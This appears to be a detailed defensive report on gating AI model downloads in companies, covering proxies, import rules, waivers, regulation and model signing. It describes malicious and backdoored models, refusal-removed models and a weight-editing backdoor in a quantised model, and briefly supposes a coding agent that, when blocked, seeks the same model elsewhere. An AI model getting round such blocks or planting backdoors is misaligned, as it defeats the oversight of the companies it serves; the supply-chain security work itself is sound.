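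A proxy needs a firewall rule that lets only the proxy connect to the hub. A machine that isn't set to use the proxy then produces an error that somebody will report, instead of fetching the model unnoticed. Blocking direct connections on the first day would break a lot of work at once, so it is safer to search the firewall and DNS logs (records of which site names machines have looked up) for machines that connect directly, correct their settings, and then block any direct connections that remain.

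Strict blocking can also push people towards routes that the company can't monitor. Sonatype's *Best Practice* warns that developers will work around obstacles, "unknowingly, or knowingly", and advises the people who run the approved route to make it easy to use. Hugging Face argues in its sales material that blocking only moves the activity to personal accounts. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for monitoring what employees use, but the argument is plausible for a company that takes weeks to approve a model and lets its staff work from home.

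### Routes that are easy to forget

**Laptops away from the office** bypass a firewall at the network's edge. A company can require an always-on VPN or send all of a laptop's traffic through an online filtering service. Sonatype advertises a connection between its blocking product and one such service, Zscaler. Without either measure, `HF_ENDPOINT` still directs Hugging Face's tools to the proxy, but nothing forces other programs to use it.

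**Other hubs** need their own rules. JFrog's Hugging Face repositories accept only huggingface.co as an outside source, so they don't cover ModelScope, Nvidia's catalogue or the Ollama library, where Cornelißen found one of the November models. Ordinary code sites also host models. Cloudera's *Host names and endpoints required for AI Studios* includes the addresses of two GitHub files with the extension `.pth`, which is the usual one for PyTorch weights. Few companies could block GitHub, because their developers need it for source code.

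**Containers and software packages** can bring in models. Weights inside a container arrive through the company's container registry, where its rules for models may not apply. Other containers may download the weights later. Hugging Face provides Dell's customers with containers that download weights when they start, so scanning them beforehand would find no model. A container doesn't automatically receive the settings of the machine it runs on, and Pulp's documentation shows how to pass `HF_ENDPOINT` to each one. Python packages can also download a model the first time somebody uses them.

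**Files passed between colleagues** bypass proxies and any rules on the hub or firewall. Somebody might download a model at home and put it on a shared drive, or copy one that the company approved for a different project. The company can restrict what its loading software will open, or search its storage for unregistered models.

**Coding agents** can fetch models without a person choosing them. An agent with terminal access can run `hf`, which Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* says can download files from the hub. On a developer's laptop, the agent will probably inherit the proxy setting. An agent running on its supplier's cloud machines probably won't, and its traffic comes from an address outside the company's ranges, so neither the firewall nor the Content Access Policy applies. The model can then enter the company with the code the agent returns. An agent that receives a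 403 may also look for the same model elsewhere. A company can reduce these risks by running agents on machines that can reach only the proxy, and by giving them their own tokens so that their downloads can be told apart from employees' in the log.

### When the gate is down

If the program that checks models stops working, a proxy can either block everything (failing closed) or let everything through (failing open). According to Kahan (2023) in *XRAY*, Artifactory blocks downloads by default when it can't reach JFrog's scanner, but an administrator can reverse this with one setting. Sonatype's product also fails closed if the company using it has turned on quarantine. Sonatype's *What happens when I request components from a proxy repository* explains that new requests receive a 403 error and wait for a check until the server returns.

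Failing open can let in a bad file even without an outage. Sonatype's *Docker Images May Bypass Firewall Quarantine During Concurrent Pulls* describes two users who request the same new container at nearly the same time. The first user waits for the check and gets a refusal. The second user's request times out before the check finishes, and the proxy delivers the container it is about to quarantine. Large models can take a long time to scan, so this may happen more often with them than with small packages.

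A failure can also disable only some policies. If Curation can't find out which project a repository belongs to, it doesn't apply that project's policies, though company-wide policies still apply. Administrators should therefore make their most important policies company-wide. They can also have JFrog email them when a repository loses its connection to Curation.

| Option | Coverage | Precision | Effort | If the gate is down |
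|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall block | All programs on the company network, for the sites on the list | A whole site at a time | Low, but host names change | Usually no outside traffic passes |
| Proxy repository | Tools redirected to it; other programs only if the firewall closes direct access | Model, revision, licence and group of users | High: a server to run, settings on every machine, waivers to handle | No new models, or unchecked ones if it fails open |
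| Content Access Policy | Visits to Hugging Face from verified company addresses | Type, publisher or repository | Moderate: the top plan, address checks, identities for automated jobs | A hub outage stops downloads too; Hugging Face documents no fallback for the policy alone |
| Curated catalogue | Only models that people take from it | Individual models | High if the company fills it, low if a cloud provider does | Its models are unavailable, except for copies already downloaded |
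| Offline mode | Hugging Face's libraries on machines with the setting | Whatever is in the cache | Low per machine, but somebody must supply the files | Cached models still load, because the setting needs no server |

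## What rules decide which models are let in?

When no company rule mentions a model that a developer requests, the gate either lets it in (default allow) or refuses it (default deny). Administrators write rules for what to refuse under default allow, and for what to permit under default deny. Default deny is safer against unknown accounts but slower, because somebody has to review every model a team wants to try, which may be ten in an afternoon when the team is comparing models.

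A company can refuse unknown models by default on the servers that run its products and allow them by default on research machines that hold no passwords or customer data. JFrog's *List of Available Conditions* covers both approaches, with one condition that blocks every package with a certain label and another that blocks every package without it. Administrators attach the labels themselves.

A policy can include a rule called a whitelist and still admit models from unlisted publishers by default. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* gives four sample rules, the first of which is a "whitelist of trusted publishers" such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A model from a listed publisher becomes available immediately and skips the later rules. Any other model is checked against the rules on file formats, training data and scan results, and is admitted if none of them flags a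 problem. A company that wants to deny by default has to add a last rule that quarantines all remaining models.

### Who published it

A list of approved publishers keeps out counterfeit models if it matches account names exactly. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, came from an account called Open-OSS.

The list of approved publishers fails if an attacker takes over an approved account. Cloudsmith's fast lane makes this worse, because anything the attacker uploads also skips the scan. Making an approved publisher one requirement among several is safer. A policy can also require a signature, which helps only if the attacker doesn't have the signing key.

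The rule blocks good models from small laboratories and individuals. This especially affects people who run models locally, because the GGUF version of a well-known model often comes from a volunteer rather than the company that trained it.

### What the files contain

Cloudsmith's format rule quarantines any model that contains pickle, PyTorch, Keras or older TensorFlow files, or a zip archive. It covers Keras because a Keras model can include a custom layer that holds code, even though the rest of the file is safe to open. The rule would have stopped the early reverse-shell models, which were pickles, but not the five malicious GGUF models of November. It also can't detect altered behaviour in any format.

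The harmless models blocked by the rule against pickle files are mostly older ones that exist only as pickles. The rule also blocks a repository that offers the same weights in both pickle and safetensors, although Transformers would load the safetensors file. A gate that filters individual files could block the pickle and let the rest through.

A rule against code blocks models that have Python files in their repositories. It would have blocked the October miners, which needed `trust_remote_code`. If it covered every kind of script, not only the files that Transformers would load, it would also have blocked the Privacy Filter counterfeit, whose victims ran a script by hand. It does not catch commands that a publisher puts in the documentation page. The harmless models it blocks are often the newest designs, which still depend on their publishers' code. JFrog's list has no condition for file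 format or Python code, so its customers would have to find such models some other way and label them.

Scan results are easy to use in a policy because someone else has done the scanning. Cloudsmith's rule uses the results that Hugging Face publishes from several scanners, and the decision log keeps each scanner's full output. JFrog looks the model up in its own catalogue instead of scanning the file during the request. JFrog's *Stop Risky Components Entering Your Software Supply Chain*, a sales page, puts the catalogue's coverage at 97.1% of the models on Hugging Face. The remaining 2.9% would be about 95,000 models, probably including a disproportionate share of the newest uploads.

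A clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe. None of the hub's scanners flagged the fake Qwen2 from March, and the Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed `qwen2-tiny`. Scanners also flag harmless files, so a policy that refuses everything they flag will wrongly block some models.

### How long it has been public

An age rule blocks a model until it has been public for a set number of days. A company using this rule hopes that others will find any problems during the wait. JFrog lets administrators choose the number of days, and its sales page describes a 14-day hold.

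Age rules come from software packages, where they were first meant to keep projects stable. Renovate, a tool that updates packages automatically, added a minimum-age setting in 2019, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Publishers on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, can withdraw a release within 72 hours, and a project that has already adopted it may stop working. In 2025 and 2026 several package managers added similar settings to keep out malicious releases.

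The evidence for waiting periods is good for packages. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of real packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A rule blocking releases less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day rule 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. These figures assume the rule has no exceptions. The package manager pnpm waits one day by default, but installs a younger release if no older one fits the request.

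A malicious package can do a lot of damage in a few hours. In 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of litellm, a Python library for calling AI models. They were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and users downloaded them more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI (2026), the main registry of Python packages. The first complaint arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. In its annual review, PyPI (2025) reported that it had handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24. Those times start with the report, so they exclude the period before anyone noticed the malware.

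Santos-Grueiro's sample contains only attacks that somebody discovered and documented, so it says nothing about malicious releases that are still online. There is also a reason to expect slower discovery for models. A hijacked package already has thousands of users, who install it within hours and complain when something looks wrong. PyPI received 13 reports about litellm. Most of the malicious models of 2026 were new repositories with few real users. The known cases allow a rough comparison:

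| Malicious models | Time online | One-day rule | Seven-day rule | 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell, March | Three days | Too short | Long enough | Long enough |
| Six repositories by anthfu, from 24 April | About two weeks before the counterfeit drew attention | Too short | Too short | Uncertain |
| The AI agent's credential stealers, 24 November | Less than a day | Long enough | Long enough | Long enough |
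| Five GGUF models by Mir2k and timdedid, from 21 November | Three to seven days | Too short | Just long enough | Long enough |

Even the 14-day rule might not have stopped the mining campaign, which started in September and whose most popular repository was still online on 28 October. So the result for packages applies only partly to models. Waiting helps, but one day is too short and seven days leaves little margin. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and an attacker who knows that companies wait a week can wait eight days before adding the payload.

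Uploading a model first and adding malicious content later gets around a waiting period only if the rule measures the age of the repository. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November and added the malicious chat templates on the 26th. A three-day rule based on the repository's age would have admitted the first model on 25 November and its malicious template on the 26th, the day it was added. If each new revision restarts the waiting period, the template has to wait three days too.

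Even if every company waits before importing new models, security researchers can still discover attacks. They found most of the 2026 models by examining the hub, not by hearing from victims, and they have no reason to wait. Altered behaviour is more likely to go undiscovered while companies wait because a scan doesn't reveal it, so the model may be just as dangerous after a year as on the day of its release.

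An age rule blocks every new model for a while, including official releases from the best-known laboratories, and it also delays fixes. JFrog lets administrators exempt a new version that fixes a known vulnerability in software their company already has. It also offers a condition that blocks anything with only one version, which it regards as often immature or unmaintained. This condition makes less sense for models, since a publisher may upload a finished model once and never need to change it.

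### Licence, origin and removed safety training

JFrog can block packages whose licence is on a forbidden list, is missing from a permitted list, or cannot be identified. Scribe Security's *Require Specified SBOM Licenses* describes a rule that looks up a model's licence through Hugging Face and checks it against a list, such as the permissive licences MIT and Apache-2.0. These rules block models whose publishers honestly declare unsuitable terms. They are becoming more useful because some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. But the rules miss models that a repackager has labelled "Apache-2.0" when the original terms forbid commercial use. They also block models whose publishers forgot to fill in the licence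 field.

Cloudsmith's rule on training data has the same weakness because it relies on the model card, a description the publisher writes. The sample rule quarantines any model whose card lists the dataset `smollm-corpus`, so a model trained on that dataset passes if the publisher leaves it off the card.

Country of origin is even harder to test. The account name identifies the uploader, who may have no connection with the laboratory that trained the model. The House report warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of where it came from. An origin rule is also a poor defence against malware. In 2026, attackers published fakes of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, so users could not learn anything about the attacker from the named developer's country. Companies adopt origin rules mainly because a law or a customer requires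 them, or because they distrust how a country's developers train their models.

Some companies also want to exclude models that no longer refuse harmful requests. These models are usually labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", Stokel-Walker reports. The method for removing refusals rests on 2024 research showing that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses, so removing that part makes the model far more compliant. A rule that searches names and tags for these words is easy to write and would have blocked Mir2k's two malicious models, although for a reason unrelated to the trojan.

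The rule misses models whose creators leave out the label, and the hub's moderation won't catch all of them. In October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but left the same creator's other "unrestricted" models online. The rule also blocks models that a company's own security team may need to test its defences. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic, argues that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

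### Which revision

The simplest useful rule may be to refuse any request without a commit hash. This ensures that the developer receives the same files that somebody checked, but it doesn't establish that they are safe. A developer who had pinned Mir2k's model on 25 November would have kept the clean template, but also the trojan that was already in the file.

This rule refuses many harmless requests because Hugging Face's libraries request the newest revision by default. The developer can usually fix this by adding the revision's hash to one line of code. Pinned models also miss later corrections, so somebody has to decide when to move to a newer revision.

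Product screens don't always show a separate status for each revision. In JFrog's model catalogue, a red "Blocked" badge means that a policy blocks the model's latest version, according to JFrog's *Viewing Curation Policy Status for AI Catalog Models*. The badge doesn't show whether an older, pinned revision would pass.

### A short policy and five requests

The following policy combines most of these conditions. It is for an imaginary company that refuses by default:

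```
A team requests a repository at some revision.

If the revision is not a full commit hash:
    REFUSE, and ask for the hash.

If a scanner reports malware in the files:
    REFUSE. Nobody can waive this.

A model is refused if its publisher is not on the approved publisher list (R1), its repository contains a pickle (R2) or a script or Python code (R3), the revision is less than 7 days old (R4), its licence is missing or not on the approved licence list (R5), or its name or tags include "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (R6). A team can still use the model if it has an unexpired waiver for that exact revision covering every rule the model breaks.

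Otherwise:
    QUARANTINE the files and notify an approver.
```

No request leads straight to a developer's machine. A model that passes every rule goes into quarantine, where people and tools can look for problems that the rules don't cover. Five invented requests show what happens:

| Request | Rules that match | Outcome | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search model from an approved publisher, in safetensors, three months old | None, once the developer adds the hash | Quarantine, then approval | Yes |
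| "Qwen4-27B" from an account that opened two days ago | R1, R4 | Refused | Yes, the model is a fake |
| A birdsong classifier from a university, published as a pickle in 2022 | R1, R2 | Refused | No, the model is harmless |
| A document reader from an approved publisher, with its own Python code | R3, which a waiver covers | Quarantine, then approval for one team | Yes |
| A chat model from an approved publisher whose account an attacker has stolen | None | Quarantine | Only if somebody finds the altered template |

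The birdsong classifier is the one that the rules block wrongly. The university isn't on the list because nobody at the company had needed its models before, and it saved the model as a pickle file because that was normal in 2022. The developer can ask the company to add the university to the list and have somebody convert the weights to safetensors on an isolated machine. That might take a day of work, and a developer who wanted to try the model for an hour may well give up.

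The document reader needs Python code that Transformers doesn't include. Before granting the waiver, a security engineer reads the code and finds that it only defines the model's layers. The waiver covers only R3, for one team and one commit hash, and ends after 60 days. If the publisher changes the code, the new revision will have a different hash, so the waiver won't cover it.

The stolen account shows the limits of the policy. The attacker changed only the chat template, nine days ago, so the publisher is approved, the format is safe, there is no script and the revision is old enough. Cloudsmith's fast lane would already have made the model available to developers, but this policy still holds it in quarantine, where an approver who compares the template with the previous revision has a good chance of noticing the extra instruction.

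### From request to approved copy

The automated part of an approval process can be fairly simple. *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025) describes an approval process built around HiddenLayer's scanner. A data scientist fills in a form on GitHub, which starts a scan. Models that pass go into the company's own storage, and a person reviews any that fail. Pearcy suggests blocking access to Hugging Face across the company so that everyone has to use the form.

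In this process, people review only the models that the scanner flags, and scanners missed several of the attacks of 2026. A more careful company would also have someone review the models that pass, at least when the publisher is new or the product can send messages and run commands. The record should name the reviewer so that, if an approved model later turns out to be malicious, the security team can ask them what they checked and why they accepted it.

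The record should also hold the source repository, the commit hash, the hash of each file, the scan results, the team and purpose, any waiver, and an expiry date. Approvals should expire because the original decision relied on the scanners and threat reports that existed at the time. When an approval expires, the company can repeat the checks, or delete the model if nobody uses it any more.

Copying an approved model into the internal store can undo part of the policy. Cloudsmith states that its trusted-publisher rule does not apply to models pushed directly into the store, because they lack the verified publisher details that come with a download from Hugging Face. Its format rule is also meant for Hugging Face models, and its scan rule depends on Hugging Face's scan results. A model that an employee uploads by hand may therefore bypass all three rules. The company should let only the approval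 system write to the store, and have that system check that the hashes match the record.

### Waivers

JFrog lets an administrator exempt a single package version from one policy, or label many versions and attach the label to several policies at once. The JFrog documentation recommends labels for broad exceptions because they save work, but a broad exception can admit packages nobody reviewed.

Santos-Grueiro studied a rule in the package manager pnpm that refuses a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. The rule blocked version 0.30.3 of axios, a popular JavaScript package, although its maintainers had published it legitimately. A developer who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in version 0.30.4, which came from an attacker. Of 4,516 public projects that had turned the rule on, 290 exempted whole packages. A waiver for a model should therefore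 name a commit hash and not just the repository.

According to JFrog's sales page, a policy can let developers get waivers instantly, without a human decision. This is reasonable for a minor licence question, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule against code. Waivers expire according to one passage on the page and "can expire" according to a later one, so a buyer should check how the setting works.

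JFrog also promises on its sales page that a developer whose request breaks a rule will automatically receive a version that complies. But its documentation lists full support for seven types of software package, and Hugging Face models aren't one of them. That may be for the best, because JFrog doesn't tell developers when it has delivered a different version, and another revision of a model can give different answers without causing an error.

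### Trying a rule before enforcing it

JFrog's *Part 1*, the opening of a workshop for new customers, recommends first blocking known malicious packages, where false blocks should be rare. The customer then runs its other rules in dry-run mode, which only records what they would have blocked, and checks for false positives. After that, it enforces the chosen rules across the organisation before adding rules for individual projects.

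The log from a dry run is easier to understand when it is grouped by model, because a long list of refusals may come from one or two popular items. When Santos-Grueiro tried pnpm's rule on the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 16 failed to install, and 14 of those failures were caused by a single release, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Reviewing and exempting that release would have prevented most of the failures.

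A dry run has drawbacks. It counts the models the rule would refuse but doesn't show which refusals would be mistakes, so somebody still has to examine the models. A two-week trial will miss a job that runs once a quarter. The rule also doesn't protect the company during the trial, since a malicious model is logged but still let in. The security team should therefore read the log every day and treat a serious match as a possible incident.

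### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", including free and open-source software, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. A downloaded model inside a product would most naturally count as such a component. The duty applies to products that a company puts on the market, so it doesn't cover a model that employees use only internally.

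The Act requires companies to verify open-source components when they integrate them, but it doesn't set an order of steps or mention blocking downloads. JFrog's sales page describes a stricter rule, claiming that companies must verify components "before integration, not after". Recital 34, in the Act's introduction, says that the right level of diligence depends on the risk and that manufacturers should consider one or more of several actions. These include checking whether the component has a CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules), looking at its history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, and running extra tests.

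The Act requires care with components, which an import gate can help to provide, but it does not require an import gate. Article 13(5) would not forbid a developer from downloading a model to an isolated machine, testing it there and rejecting it. JFrog is right that checking components only after selling the product would be too late, and the most sensible way to comply is to check a model before building it into a product.

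Curation's log of requests and refusals would be only a small part of the documentation the Act requires, although the same sales page describes it as the required evidence. Manufacturers must also assess the risks of the whole product, include the assessment in its technical documentation, and record the vulnerabilities they learn of. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to whoever maintains the component and fix it.

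The recital's suggestions suit ordinary software better than model weights. A poisoned model is unlikely to appear in a database of software vulnerabilities, and many publishers never issue security updates for their models. Extra testing is probably the most useful suggestion. Under recital 51, the risk assessment for products that EU law also classifies as high-risk AI should consider attacks such as data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data.

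The duty doesn't apply yet because the Act's main obligations start on 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance, published in July 2026, has 67 practical examples but isn't binding.

### Bans by country

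US defence law already bans some AI by origin. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 prohibits the Defense Department from using or buying AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, and extends the ban to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism. Another section requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

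The ban also applies to private defence contractors through their contracts, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). A list of banned account names won't be enough for them, because the law also covers AI from companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in a database of AI laws, describes these criteria. The law firm Freshfields advises that contractors will have to investigate where an AI system came from and who owns its developer.

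Congress is considering wider bans. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop the federal government from buying software built on a restricted model, even if an American company wrote the software. Neither proposal would ban Chinese models from ordinary commercial use, but Zhou expects that some companies with government customers may avoid them anyway.

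The Senate draft also covers "derivative models", which include restricted models that somebody has retrained, compressed or merged with others, and models trained on a restricted model's output (distillation). A gate can find a close copy by comparing weights, but a distilled model may share no weights with the restricted model, so inspecting its files might not show where it came from. The contractor would then have to rely on what the publisher discloses. Many US companies would start with poor records, since the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

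## What does a signature prove about a model?

A digital signature ties a model's files to a particular signer, so the import gate can check a copy from any source, including another hub or a colleague's drive. This gives the gate a check besides the publisher's account, which an attacker may have taken over.

### Three files, one of them changed

The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. It then computes a signature from the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest.

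Suppose a publisher signs a model consisting of three files, and an attacker who runs a download site offers an altered copy. The attacker has edited `tokenizer_config.json`, a configuration file that can hold the chat template, so that the model recommends a certain download link. The company's verifying program first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes listed in the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

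| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the received file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 9c41… | 9c41… | Yes |
| `config.json` | e07b… | e07b… | Yes |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 51d8… | a6f2… | No |

One mismatch makes the whole verification fail, even if the weights are intact. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with IBM's Granite 3.2. After the user deletes `config.json` from the signed folder, the program reports a signature mismatch.

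The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign the altered manifest with a new key, but that signature would not be the publisher's. The company therefore has to specify whose signature it expects and refuse unsigned models. It also needs to pin the revision it wants, because the publisher's signature on an old version with a known flaw is still valid.

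A valid signature may not cover every file in a model's folder. Nvidia's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to signed folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, explains that strict verification should fail if anyone has added a file since signing, but that an option allows unsigned additions. With that option on, a signed model could still pass verification after an attacker added a Python file. The signer can also leave files out of the manifest. An example in the documentation of Sigstore, an open-source signing project, leaves out `README.md`, which holds a model's documentation page on Hugging Face. Somebody could then add a harmful command to that page without invalidating the signature.

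### Keys, certificates and logins

The main standard for signing models is the Open Source Security Foundation's OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers can use it with any model format without repackaging the weights. One signature covers the whole folder. Red Hat points out that if publishers signed each file separately, users could combine signed files that were never meant to go together.

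OMS lets the signer establish an identity in several ways. The simplest is a bare key, but it doesn't include a name, so the company has to get the public key from a source it trusts. With a certificate, a certificate authority, which may be a commercial firm or the company's own IT department, vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation.

The remaining option uses a login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer or an automated training job logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this login to the signature. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so people can still verify the model after the certificate expires. The company checking the model specifies which login and provider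 it expects.

Signing through a login leaves no permanent key for a thief to steal, and a publisher can watch the log of signatures for ones it didn't make. But someone who takes over the login can sign in its owner's name, and the log won't help if nobody reads it. A signature also doesn't record where a copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two sites has the same signature on both, so a company can't use the signature to check that a model arrived through its proxy.

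### From a signed claim to a rule

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, treats a signature as a way of attaching a name to a claim. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files), provenance (how somebody made the model, and from what) and other properties, such as a test score. Each can become a rule of the form "accept only if identity A signed claim B":

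| Claim | Example of a rule | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Accept only if IBM signed the manifest and every file matches it | IBM's original files could be harmful |
| Provenance | Accept only if our conversion server signed a statement that it made this file from approved weights | The approved weights could be harmful, or an attacker could control the server |
| Other property | Accept only if our security team signed a statement that this exact model passed its tests | The tests could miss a trigger |

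The gate first checks whether the company trusts the signer for this kind of claim, then verifies the signature, and then compares the claim with the company's policy. The policy can also include conditions that don't depend on a signed claim, such as a ban on pickle files. If a signer turns out to have lied, the company can stop trusting that identity, though it may already have used the model. CoSAI recommends verifying a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it, because somebody could change the files in between.

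So far, OMS mainly supports the integrity claim. In September 2025, CoSAI described signed provenance as an aim for future releases. A company that wants to set rules about provenance or test results will probably have to produce for itself most of the signed statements those rules require.

Sigstore has also built a tool that enforces such a rule on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, an administrator specifies the expected signer, and a small program verifies the model before the application starts. If verification fails, the application doesn't start. Sigstore introduced the tool as alpha software, and it checks only applications that carry a certain label when Kubernetes creates them, so a team that forgets the label can run an unverified model. The tool also acts only after import and doesn't check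 models on developers' laptops. An import gate could run the same verification while a model is in quarantine.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed the model and that the signed files have not changed since. It does not show that the publisher is honest, that the training data was clean or that the model behaves safely. Nvidia states in its guide, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe", and tells publishers to scan and review a folder before signing it. Mir2k, the account behind November's trojan models, could have signed both models, then signed them again after adding the malicious chat templates. Every signature would have been valid, and only a gate with a list of accepted signers would have refused the models.

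An honest publisher can also sign a harmful file by mistake. In 2020 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed validly signed updates that contained malware, because attackers had broken into the system that built the updates. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could alter it in between.

Nvidia signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering. The catalogue also includes models trained by other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Nvidia's signature on one of these shows that Nvidia published the copy, but it is weaker evidence of the model's origin than a signature from the company that trained it would be.

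### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

Any change to the weight files, even a harmless one, invalidates the signature. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and converting a pickle to safetensors both do this. A company that converts a signed model should verify the original first, then sign the result with its own key.

The problem is harder with quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Most people who run models locally use these copies, and usually someone other than the original developer made them. The developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. The quantiser can sign it, but the signature would be just as valid if the quantiser had inserted a backdoor. To check that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare hashes.

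Publishers rarely disclose enough for anyone to repeat a model's conversion. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file they could assess. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because the GGUF format has no field for how the conversion software was built.

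The files can sometimes be reproduced, however. Liu and Tsai tried eight from four repositories and matched one exactly using only the published information. When they added the precision used for each block of weights and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they matched seven of the eight on a PC with an x86 processor. The compiler setting alone would make most new conversions identical across machines, with almost no loss of quality, but as of September it was not the default in llama.cpp, the main conversion software.

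Until conversions are repeatable, an attacker can hide small changes among the ordinary differences between machines. Liu and Tsai edited the weights for one word in a small Qwen model, with changes too small for their statistical checks to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Comparing the model's hashes with those of an exact rebuild would have revealed the edits.

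They propose that quantisers sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion, so that independent groups can repeat it and publish the results. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif goes further and proposes a chain of signatures from the training data to the model's answers. Repeating a conversion would still not detect a model designed by its developer to misbehave only after quantisation, because a conversion done honestly would reproduce the attack.

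### Who signs, and who checks

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in NGC and marked it with a "Signed" badge, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Customers still have to verify the signatures themselves. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its packaged software for running models, automatically checks only checksums (hashes used to detect changed files). To verify the signature, the customer has to find the model's version tag, download the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and run a separate command. The certificate comes from Nvidia's site, and an attacker who controlled the site could replace it along with the model, so a company should keep a trusted copy of the certificate.

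IBM began signing its Granite models on Hugging Face with version 4.0. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users verify versions up to 4.2 by checking for a specific IBM login recorded through Sigstore. Version 5.0 and later use a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. A gate that accepted only the old login would refuse Granite 5.0 until somebody updated the rule. IBM also lists certificate fingerprints that users must see during verification, presumably because DigiCert issues certificates to many other organisations. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that changes may break existing set-ups.

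The evidence for Kaggle, Google's hub, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google integrated OMS into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In that design, the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything, which should help adoption, but someone who uploads a model from a stolen account would also get a valid signature.

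Hugging Face doesn't appear to display or enforce model signatures. The security features listed beside its *Malware Scanning* include several scanners and signed commits (changes to a repository), but no check of model signatures. IBM's signature is a file in the model's folder, and users have to verify it themselves. In June 2026 Hugging Face began letting automated jobs publish models without a stored access token. This removes a secret that thieves could steal, but doesn't add anything that people downloading the model can verify.

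An organisation can get a "Verified" badge on Hugging Face when a member confirms an email address at the organisation's domain. The badge can easily be mistaken for a model signature, but it belongs to the account. It therefore stays in place if an attacker takes over the account, and it isn't included with copies of the model.

Individual commits can have a "Verified" badge too. Git, the system that records changes to repositories, lets people put any name on a commit, as Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains. The badge shows that someone signed the commit with a key registered to the account. A thief who controls the account could probably register a new key and get the badge. A proxy also can't easily repeat the check, because it would need the users' public keys. Hugging Face did not publish them when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* appeared in 2024,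 so the study had to rely on the website's own result.

The available measurements of signing on Hugging Face are old and cover commits, not model signatures. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%, and only two verified organisations had any. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in open-source software generally were signed, though a share of commits isn't directly comparable with a share of repositories. Nobody seems to have published a count of OMS signatures.

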